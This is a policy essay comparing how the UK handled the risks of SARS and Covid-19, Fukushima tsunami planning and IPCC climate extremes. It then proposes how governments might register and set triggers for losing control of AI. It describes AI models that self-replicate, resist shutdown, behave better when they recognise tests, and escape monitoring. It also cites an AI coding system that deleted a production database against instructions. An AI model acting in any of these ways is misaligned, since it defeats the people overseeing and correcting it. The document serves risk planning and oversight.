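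Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in the risk assessments that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, it received only interim plans from two public health bodies, and it was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

The Inquiry rejected some witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already made another coronavirus outbreak foreseeable, even at pandemic scale. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies secretariat, said in defence that her staff lacked the capacity to write many pandemic scenarios. That constraint was real, but one extra scenario for a coronavirus pandemic would have filled the largest gap.

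This case is a problem for critics of separate lists, because both diseases were in the same assessment, on the same scales, and officials still made the mistake. They could make it again with AI if they added loss of control to the National Risk Register but described only an episode that engineers end within an hour. The low impact score could lead them to conclude that nobody needed a plan for anything worse.

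### What the government changed after Covid-19

The Inquiry recommended that governments assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single reasonable worst-case ones. It also wanted them to give less weight to likelihood, "since there should be planning for unlikely events too". It thought that whole-system emergencies, which affect all of government and society, "ought to be treated in a wholly different category from other risks". It defined this category by how far the harm would spread, not by how improbable the emergency was, and did not ask for a separate list of unlikely events. The Inquiry wanted the Cabinet Office to take over preparation for whole-system emergencies from individual departments.

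Giving less weight to likelihood makes it harder to set priorities, and officials who ignored likelihood entirely could not decide whether to spend more on floods or on asteroids. The advice makes most sense where probability estimates are poor, or where officials are checking for a capability, such as mass testing, that they would need in many different emergencies.

In January 2025, the UK government (2025) agreed that planners should not use one scenario in isolation, but it kept the reasonable worst case as "the appropriate benchmark for developing generic response capabilities". It also kept lead departments, with a stronger role for the Cabinet Office. It promised to pilot, by 2026, a method based on preparedness instead of likelihood. In a progress report that July, the UK government (2025) said work on the pilot had begun. It also said the Cabinet Office now shared leadership of each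 whole-system risk and had written internal plans with thresholds for taking charge of the response.

A year later, the UK government was still testing national capabilities against reasonable worst cases. It was also still reviewing how to include multiple scenarios, with changes due from 2027. Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, reported that ministers had avoided creating an independent statutory body for resilience, which the Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, considered her most important proposal. The Cabinet Office has since piloted panels of outside experts to examine the government's plans.

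Officials have changed pandemic planning more than they have changed the general method. In a later edition of the classified assessment, excerpted in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Human, Animal and Plant Disease* (2024), they made the pandemic scenario more generic and raised the estimated likelihood of both pandemics and emerging diseases. They still assumed a respiratory disease, an assumption the Cabinet Office justified by the record of pandemics since 1900. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026) replaced a 2011 strategy that covered only influenza.

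The UK government (2026) made the health department responsible for carrying out the new strategy and for adapting the respiratory plan to diseases that spread through food, water, blood, sex, touch, or carriers such as mosquitoes. Local emergency responders have a legal duty to maintain emergency plans. Organisations funded by the National Health Service must, under their contracts, maintain and test plans for new pandemics.

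The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) has separate scenarios for influenza and coronavirus pandemics. This corrects the 2019 omission, although the coronavirus scenario closely resembles Covid-19, with 100,000 deaths in the first year. The agency expects other emerging infections, such as Ebola and Nipah virus, to have a minor or limited impact, partly because it assumes that early detection and response will work. Officials made the same kind of assumption about SARS. For bird flu, however, the agency refers readers to the pandemic scenario if an outbreak becomes a pandemic.

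The agency did not assess "Disease X", a hypothetical pathogen that could cause a serious international outbreak, because it thought its method didn't suit an entirely hypothetical threat. It expects such a disease to resemble one of its existing scenarios but cannot guarantee this. Officials could give the same reason for leaving out loss of control over AI, but the nearest scenario in the register is a cyber attack, which calls for a different response.

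### Accidents beyond the design basis

Nuclear regulators decide in advance which accidents a plant must withstand. The plant must survive these design-basis accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe, without releasing more radiation than the rules allow, usually even if one safety component also fails. Beyond-design-basis accidents, such as the loss of all electrical power for several days, are worse or involve more failures, and may melt the reactor's fuel.

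Before 2011, many regulators handled these worse accidents under looser rules or left them to the industry. In 1992, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission encouraged operators to prepare for severe accidents but did not require it. Its 1990 design guide did not require them to consider a long power failure, because they could expect to restore the supply.

No plant can withstand everything, so regulators have to decide which hazards it must be designed for. European regulators, for example, now ask operators to design for natural hazards with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year. That is a demanding standard for one site, but if 200 independent sites only just met it, a hazard worse than the design allowed for would strike one of them about once every 50 years. The industry as a whole should therefore expect to need plans for the hazards that each plant's designers left out.

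The original design of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of one that came from Chile in 1960. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002. In 2008, its staff calculated a height of up to 15.7 metres by assuming a major earthquake in the ocean trench off Fukushima. TEPCO's managers asked an engineering society to study the question. The company raised its estimate to 6.1 metres in 2009 and gave the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011.

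Four days later, a tsunami about 13 metres high struck the plant. The water reached 14 to 15 metres above sea level around the reactors, which stood on ground at 10 metres. The flooding disabled almost all the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. One air-cooled generator on higher ground kept working and saved two other reactors.

TEPCO had reason to doubt that such a wave was extremely unlikely. In 2002, a government research body had put the chance of a large tsunami-causing earthquake at about 6% over 30 years for any one stretch of the trench, or roughly 0.2% a year, which is 20 times the European standard. Seismologists disputed the estimate. The 2011 earthquake was much larger than the one the estimate described, but the 15.7-metre result did not depend on an earthquake that large.

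The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, sent a mission to Japan and concluded that the plant had too few layers of protection against tsunamis. In a later report, quoted by the International Business Times, it found "not sufficient consideration of low probability, high consequence external events". It also criticised TEPCO for taking no interim measures after the higher estimates, and the regulator for not requiring prompt action.

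Such measures could have been modest. At Tokai Daini, a plant further south, the operator began raising a wall around its cooling pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after the local government published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres there. Water came through an unfinished part of the wall and disabled one pump, but two others kept emergency generators running.

Japan created a new nuclear regulator in 2012, and in July 2013 it required existing and new plants to take precautions against severe accidents. In March 2020, Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at its Sendai plant because it had missed the deadline to build a backup control facility. According to the IAEA, other countries conducted "stress tests" against extreme natural hazards and installed extra supplies of power and water. The IAEA also advised operators to plan for accidents at several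 reactors at once and to practise for severe accidents.

The United States did not go as far. In 2012, its Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to keep portable equipment that could cool the fuel after a total loss of power, and in 2019 it made this a permanent rule. But the commissioners voted three to two to drop a proposal that would have made every plant protect this equipment against floods and earthquakes as severe as updated estimates indicated, leaving those hazards to case-by-case review.

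Engineers still use a design basis, and Fukushima is not a good argument against having one. The more useful lesson for AI is that TEPCO's 2008 calculation gave the company evidence that an excluded event might belong in the main plan, but no rule required it to act by a certain date. An AI company could similarly find signs of self-copying in a model, commission another study and continue training in the meantime.

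### Climate extremes beside the likely range

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, keeps extreme outcomes in the same report as its main projections. Its Sixth Assessment Report, whose volume on physical science came out in 2021, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%. The IPCC defines low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes as those whose probability is "low or not well known", so the label covers both events that scientists consider improbable and events whose probability they cannot estimate.

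Sea-level projections are the clearest example. If emissions are very high, the IPCC considers a rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 likely. It also says it cannot rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists do not fully understand how ice sheets collapse. It shows this higher rise as a dashed line on the same chart. A harbour engineer can see both projections together but gets no probability for the higher one, so she cannot calculate the expected loss from it.

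Outcomes above the likely range are not necessarily rare. A range with a 66% probability leaves a 34% chance of an outcome outside it. If that chance were split evenly above and below the range, a rise of more than 1.01 metres would have a 17% probability under those emissions. That would score the same as a pandemic on the UK's likelihood scale.

The IPCC has moved some extreme possibilities into its main range as research improved. In 2007, it projected that sea level would rise 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century, but it left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, which it could not yet model well. In 2013, it included an estimate of those changes, and the top of its likely range rose to 0.98 metres by 2100, measured from a slightly different baseline. Until then, anyone who used the 2007 range without reading the caveat would have underestimated the risk.

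The IPCC cannot make governments prepare for extreme cases, but some include them in their own rules. The Environment Agency in England, for example, advises developers of nationally significant infrastructure to test their designs against a sea level rise of 1.9 metres by 2100. This applies the extreme case where failure would do the most damage, without requiring every seaside house to meet the same standard.

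Some researchers think scientists have studied extreme climate outcomes too little, even though these appear beside the main projections. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) called the possibility of worldwide social collapse or human extinction from climate change "dangerously underexplored". They cited text-mining research which found that IPCC reports covered warming of at least 3°C less often than its probability warranted. They blamed the IPCC's need for consensus, the focus of international agreements on 1.5°C and 2°C, and a scientific culture that avoids dramatic claims. They proposed research on how warming might cause mass deaths and set off conflicts or financial crises, and asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change.

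Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied the same year, in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, that climate researchers already overused extreme scenarios. Many studies assume very high emissions that now look implausible, and readers can mistake the results for a forecast. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks were still neglected and that high warming could occur without the highest emissions if the climate responded more strongly than expected.

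Both sides may be right because they are partly counting different things. Hundreds of studies could estimate crop yields under extreme emissions while hardly any examined whether several failed harvests would lead to war. AI research could develop the same imbalance, with many tests of whether a model can copy itself and few studies of what a government would do if one did.

### Owners, duties and routes back

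The table compares who was responsible for the extreme cases, what the rules required and how a case could return to the main plan.

| Extreme case | Owner | Binding duties | Route back into the main plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-influenza pandemic in the UK, before 2020 | Health department | General duties to hold emergency plans | Regular reassessment, which kept a small scenario in 2014, 2016 and 2019 |
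| Severe nuclear accidents in Japan, before 2011 | Plant operators | None specific to severe accidents | New hazard estimates, with no deadline for acting on them |
| Severe nuclear accidents in Japan, since 2013 | Plant operators, under a new regulator | Legal requirements with deadlines | Regulator can apply new rules to existing plants |
| Extreme climate outcomes in IPCC reports | No single owner | None from the IPCC | The next assessment, usually after six to eight years |

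Making an organisation responsible for a risk did little by itself. The UK's health department was responsible for the risk of a new disease but could not produce a national plan for one, and TEPCO was responsible for the tsunami risk but put off acting on it. Japan's present rules set deadlines, and they have already forced an operator to shut down a reactor. Three fields are too few to prove that deadlines make the difference, but they suggest that naming a responsible department is not enough. In the UK, the science department is responsible for the risk of losing control of AI, but ministers have not said what evidence would justify adding it to the national register.

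Regulators can also move a risk into the main rules before a disaster. In 1988, the United States required every nuclear plant to be able to cope with a total loss of alternating-current power for a set period, often four or eight hours, after analysts found that these losses contributed heavily to the risk of a meltdown. That was too short for an accident like Fukushima, where the power was off for days, but it was more than Japan required.

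### Why AI is a harder case

As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, AI forecasters have no record or theory comparable to those in these fields. Engineers can calculate a tsunami's height from the earthquake's size and the shape of the seabed. Climate scientists can test their models against past temperatures, and pandemic planners in the UK can study the six major pandemics it has faced since 1900. Regulators can also require a sea wall to be 15 metres high, but they have no comparable unit for specifying an AI safeguard.

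TEPCO had a tsunami model and did not act on its result, so better evidence would not have prevented every mistake. AI companies can therefore learn from TEPCO's failure to set a deadline, although they can't use its tsunami calculations to estimate the probability of losing control of AI.

An AI model may recognise a test and behave better during it, whereas measuring a tsunami doesn't change its size. AI also changes too quickly for some of these procedures. The IPCC's six-year delay in including ice sheets caused problems for coastal planners, but a similar delay would be far worse for AI, where forecasters have substantially revised their expectations within three months.

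Inquiries usually follow disasters, so the best-documented cases are those in which people prepared too little. The UK also had the opposite experience, during the swine flu pandemic of 2009. Officials published a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths, and the country spent about £1.2 billion on its response. The pandemic killed 457 people in the UK. In her review of the response, Deirdre Hine recorded unease that people could mistake such a scenario for a prediction.

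## How could a separate process for unlikely AI risks be designed?

A process for unlikely AI risks has to guard against preparing too little, as the UK did for Covid-19, and too much, as it did for swine flu. The table compares four designs, which a government could combine.

| Design | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| One list with a wider impact scale | New scores for the most harmful risks | Officials describe only a mild scenario, so it scores low |
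| Two linked lists with reclassification triggers | Repeated testing, and staff to keep the lists consistent | The triggering evidence comes too late, or nobody reports it |
| A protected budget or named owner | Money that officials cannot move to a better use | The owner does little or lacks the power to act |
| Planning for shared consequences | Backup supplies and exercises across many services | The cause keeps doing damage, or nobody survives to recover |

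### One list with a wider impact scale

The simplest design is to put loss of control in the main register and add rows above the current top impact score. Officials would have to rescore only the entries currently scored in the top row.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offer a way to grade such entries in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage. They propose three grades:

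- Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to stop. In one real case, an AI coding system wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

Deviation, the lowest of the three grades, covers damage of up to $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues based that limit on the $1 billion threshold that US officials set in 2011 for treating a cyber attack on data as a national-level event, and adjusted it for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict and none was a deviation. They therefore reserve the term "loss of control" for the two higher grades. They worry that if officials apply it to every malfunction, they will be "crying wolf" and people will dismiss the real danger as speculative.

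A register that copied this dollar scale would produce some odd results. The US officials used a threshold of only $100 million for floods and earthquakes, so an AI failure that did $500 million of damage would be a deviation, while an equally costly flood would be a national event. The scale's highest value is about $550 trillion, for extinction, which is less than $70,000 for each person alive. Stix and colleagues also used a single estimate for both the severity of a harm and the difficulty of stopping it, so a huge loss that engineers can stop in an hour could appear the same on their chart as a smaller one that nobody can stop. A register could avoid this by scoring deaths, cost and difficulty of containment separately.

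The playbook gives no probabilities, so officials would have to get them elsewhere. A 2025 bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. But the bill's definition of loss of control includes any system that deviates from its operators' rules, so the resulting estimate might be of little use for judging how likely a catastrophe is.

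China has come close to adopting a single list. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 includes AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyber attacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The plan brings AI to the attention of people who prepare for other disasters, although "AI security" could cover much besides loss of control.

### Two linked lists with reclassification triggers

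If officials keep loss of control on a second list, they need a trigger for moving it to the main one. The UK and OpenAI have both adopted two lists, and the UK Government intends readers to use its chronic and acute assessments "as a package". Neither the UK nor OpenAI has published a trigger for loss of control. In a RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in emergency planning, with no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should set off an emergency response.

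The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a guide for policymakers, recommends that governments track a few indicators, such as how long AI systems can work alone and how much they contribute to AI research, and tie them to decision points. The federation, a think tank, produced the guide's parent report, *Converging Risks* (2026), with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The report tells policymakers to ask what evidence would support or challenge a risk, and whether it is likely to arrive in time for them to change course. A trigger that required a loss of control would fail the second test, because the evidence, though strong, would arrive after the emergency had begun.

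Earlier evidence could come from tests of the abilities a system would need to escape control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), drawn up with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for researchers to measure abilities such as self-replication and shutdown resistance, and to define clear red lines. Casper and Mindermann caution that the results are evidence about individual abilities and do not show that current systems could escape control altogether.

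Test results also depend on the tools, task and computing budget that testers give the model. A trigger has to specify these conditions, or a company could avoid setting it off by testing the model with fewer tools or less computing power. Officials could use exercises to choose which observation should be the trigger. RAND's *Day After AGI* series simulates a meeting of senior US security officials who face a crisis that also shows where AI is heading. Organisers could ask the players which earlier sign would have persuaded them to act, and that sign could become the trigger.

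### A protected budget or a named owner

A named owner has to answer for an extreme risk even when ministers are busy with more likely ones. *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* proposed eight Government Risk Ownership Units for the day-to-day management of such risks. Ord told the Lords that a unit of this kind in the health department could take biological risks, for instance, and a climate unit could concentrate on the roughly 5% chance of more than six degrees of warming. A defence unit's tasks would include keeping AI out of nuclear command systems.

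The UK has adopted part of this design by making the science department responsible for loss of control. But the owner of a risk also needs legal powers. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a September 2025 report in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that the government lacked "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". In the earlier example, the minister could pay for a shutdown plan and still be unable to make a private data centre follow it.

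Risk owners may also judge their own work too kindly. In evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, James Ginns used the example of a novel pathogen to argue that somebody outside should oversee the owners of a serious risk.

A protected budget can also protect wasteful spending, which an expiry date would limit. Suppose the owner received £10 million a year for three years, after which the money stopped unless outside reviewers found that it had produced a tested plan. The money could pay for measures that Somani and colleagues recommend, such as emergency exercises, research on containment and a channel through which AI companies' employees can report dangers. Reviewers could easily check whether an exercise had taken place, but they would find it much harder to tell whether it had made catastrophe less likely.

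### Planning for shared consequences

Officials can also prepare for effects such as power cuts and overwhelmed hospitals, whatever causes them. This is the most widely adopted of the four designs in the UK. The government's *Resilience Action Plan* accepts that it is "impossible to prepare for every risk" and tries to close gaps common to many risks. For international crises, Chatham House, another think tank, recommends ready-made tools that organisations can adapt to different AI emergencies. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

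In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of AI risk, so they want governments to become better at limiting harm from whatever happens. Many of the policies they list would help in any future, including early warning systems, technical expertise in government and legal protection for whistleblowers. They would also cautiously encourage competition and open models, though they concede this might make a superintelligent system harder to control. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Jackson adds that damaging AI incidents may keep happening, in which case resilience would be useful repeatedly.

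Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Astronomers settled the question by continuing to track that particular asteroid, so the comparison supports a watch list better than it supports general resilience.

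The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to labeling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues more bluntly that resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. The essay calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

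The essay is right that no stock of generators would help after extinction, but its objection does not apply to disasters that people could survive. Eight of the 12 scenarios in the playbook were of this kind, though that count reflects what researchers have described in detail, not what is likely. Resilience might also prevent some disasters from becoming permanent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that security engineering can, in some cases, make regaining control possible, though costly. For instance, even a very capable system would remain vulnerable if people could always cut the power by hand.

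General resilience also makes drastic measures easier to use. To contain a hostile AI system, officials might have to shut down networks, data centres or even the electricity supply, and they would hesitate less if hospitals and food suppliers could keep operating. But if officials restored power before removing every copy of the system, the emergency could start again. The same paper therefore recommends plans specific to AI. For accidental failures, it suggests automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on stock markets. For a system that resists, it instead suggests a planned series of increasingly severe steps.

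Planning for shared consequences also has to compete for funding. In their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

### A worked register entry

The entry below combines a second list, a named owner and a trigger. In this hypothetical example, the UK's science department keeps the entry on its own AI risk register until the trigger moves it to the National Risk Register. **Every figure, date and threshold is invented for illustration.** The first three rows follow *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), which describes each risk as a hazard, an event and a consequence. The paper also treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and this entry covers only the sudden kind.

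| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An AI agent that can copy itself, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown |
| Event | Copies run outside the developer's systems, and nobody can stop them for at least 72 hours |
| Consequence | More than 1,000 deaths in the UK as electricity, hospitals or other essential services fail |
| Period | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031 |
| Probability | 1.9%, with a range of 0.4 to 6.5% |
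| Dependence on the main forecast | 3% (range 1 to 8%) if AI automates most AI research in the period, and 0.2% (0.05 to 0.5%) if it does not; the main forecast gives automation a 60% chance (40 to 80%) |
| Indicators | Results of copying and shutdown tests; length of tasks that agents finish alone; share of AI research that AI performs; break-ins by AI agents |
| Owner | A named director in the science department, with a reviewer from the Cabinet Office |
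| Review date | 31 March 2027, then every three months, and within 14 days if the main forecast for automation moves by ten percentage points |
| Trigger | Two independent teams find that a model can copy itself to another machine and keep running for 24 hours after a shutdown order, or an AI system does this outside a test |
| Required action | Entry in the National Risk Register within 30 days, and a shutdown plan tested with data-centre operators within 90 |

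The central probability is 0.60 × 3% + 0.40 × 0.2%, or about 1.9%. Using all the lowest figures gives 0.4%, and all the highest gives 6.5%. If forecasters raised the chance of automation from 60% to 90%, the central probability would rise to 2.7%.

On the UK's scale, a 1.9% chance over five years scores 3 for likelihood, and the consequence scores 5 for impact. If officials believed these figures, they could not exclude the risk from the main register as improbable, because it would be more likely than many entries already there. They could exclude it only by arguing that the evidence was too thin. The trigger therefore depends on a test result or an incident, not on the estimate passing a threshold.

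### A false alarm and a missed warning

Suppose that in May 2028 an evaluator reports that a model copied itself and ignored a shutdown order. A second team repeats the test and finds that a software fault stopped the order from reaching the model. The entry stays on the science department's list, and the false alarm has taken up a few weeks of specialists' time. If the process had required only one result, officials might have announced a new national risk and withdrawn it a month later, and ministers might have taken the next alarm less seriously.

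Requiring two positive results also means missing more real dangers. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models could survive a shutdown order, and that each test detects 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the two tests err independently, requiring both to be positive would miss an average of 3.6 of those 10 models, compared with 2 for a single test, while reducing false alarms from 4.5 to about 0.2.

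| Rule for setting off the trigger | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive result from either test | 9.6 | 0.4 | 8.8 |
| A positive result from a single test | 8 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Positive results from both tests | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

Officials could let a positive result from either test start steps that take little effort, such as warning the register team and drafting the new entry. The move itself could require positive results from both.

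The table is too optimistic if a model can recognise both tests and behave well in each. If such a model later copied itself to rented computers, the trigger would work only if the developer noticed and told the government. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on developers' own evaluations and monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders. Reporting laws help somewhat. California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents that include loss of control, but according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the European reporting duty has important limitations, and incidents like the Hugging Face break-in could go unreported.

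That break-in also exposes a gap in the illustrative entry. The trigger would apply only if OpenAI's agents had also copied themselves and kept running for a day after a shutdown order. The break-in alone would count only as an indicator, which the owner might not consider until the next quarterly review. Officials could close the gap by requiring a review within 14 days of any break-in by an AI agent. Stix and colleagues do not count minor deviations as loss of control, but they accept that some may be "canaries in the coal mine".

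As a further safeguard, an entry would also move to the main register if its owner could not show at a review that the tests still worked on the newest models. At present, thin evidence tends to keep a risk off that register. Reversing this would produce more false alarms, but adding an entry takes little work, and officials could remove it if better tests found no danger.

Even with these changes, the entry would miss a gradual loss of control, which Stix and colleagues call a "creeping problem" because people may be unable to say when control was lost. That risk needs its own entry, with indicators such as how often staff overrule an AI system's recommendations. A 30-day deadline also wouldn't help once a sudden emergency had begun. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions, so the shutdown plan would have to include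 circuit-breakers that work without waiting for a minister's decision.
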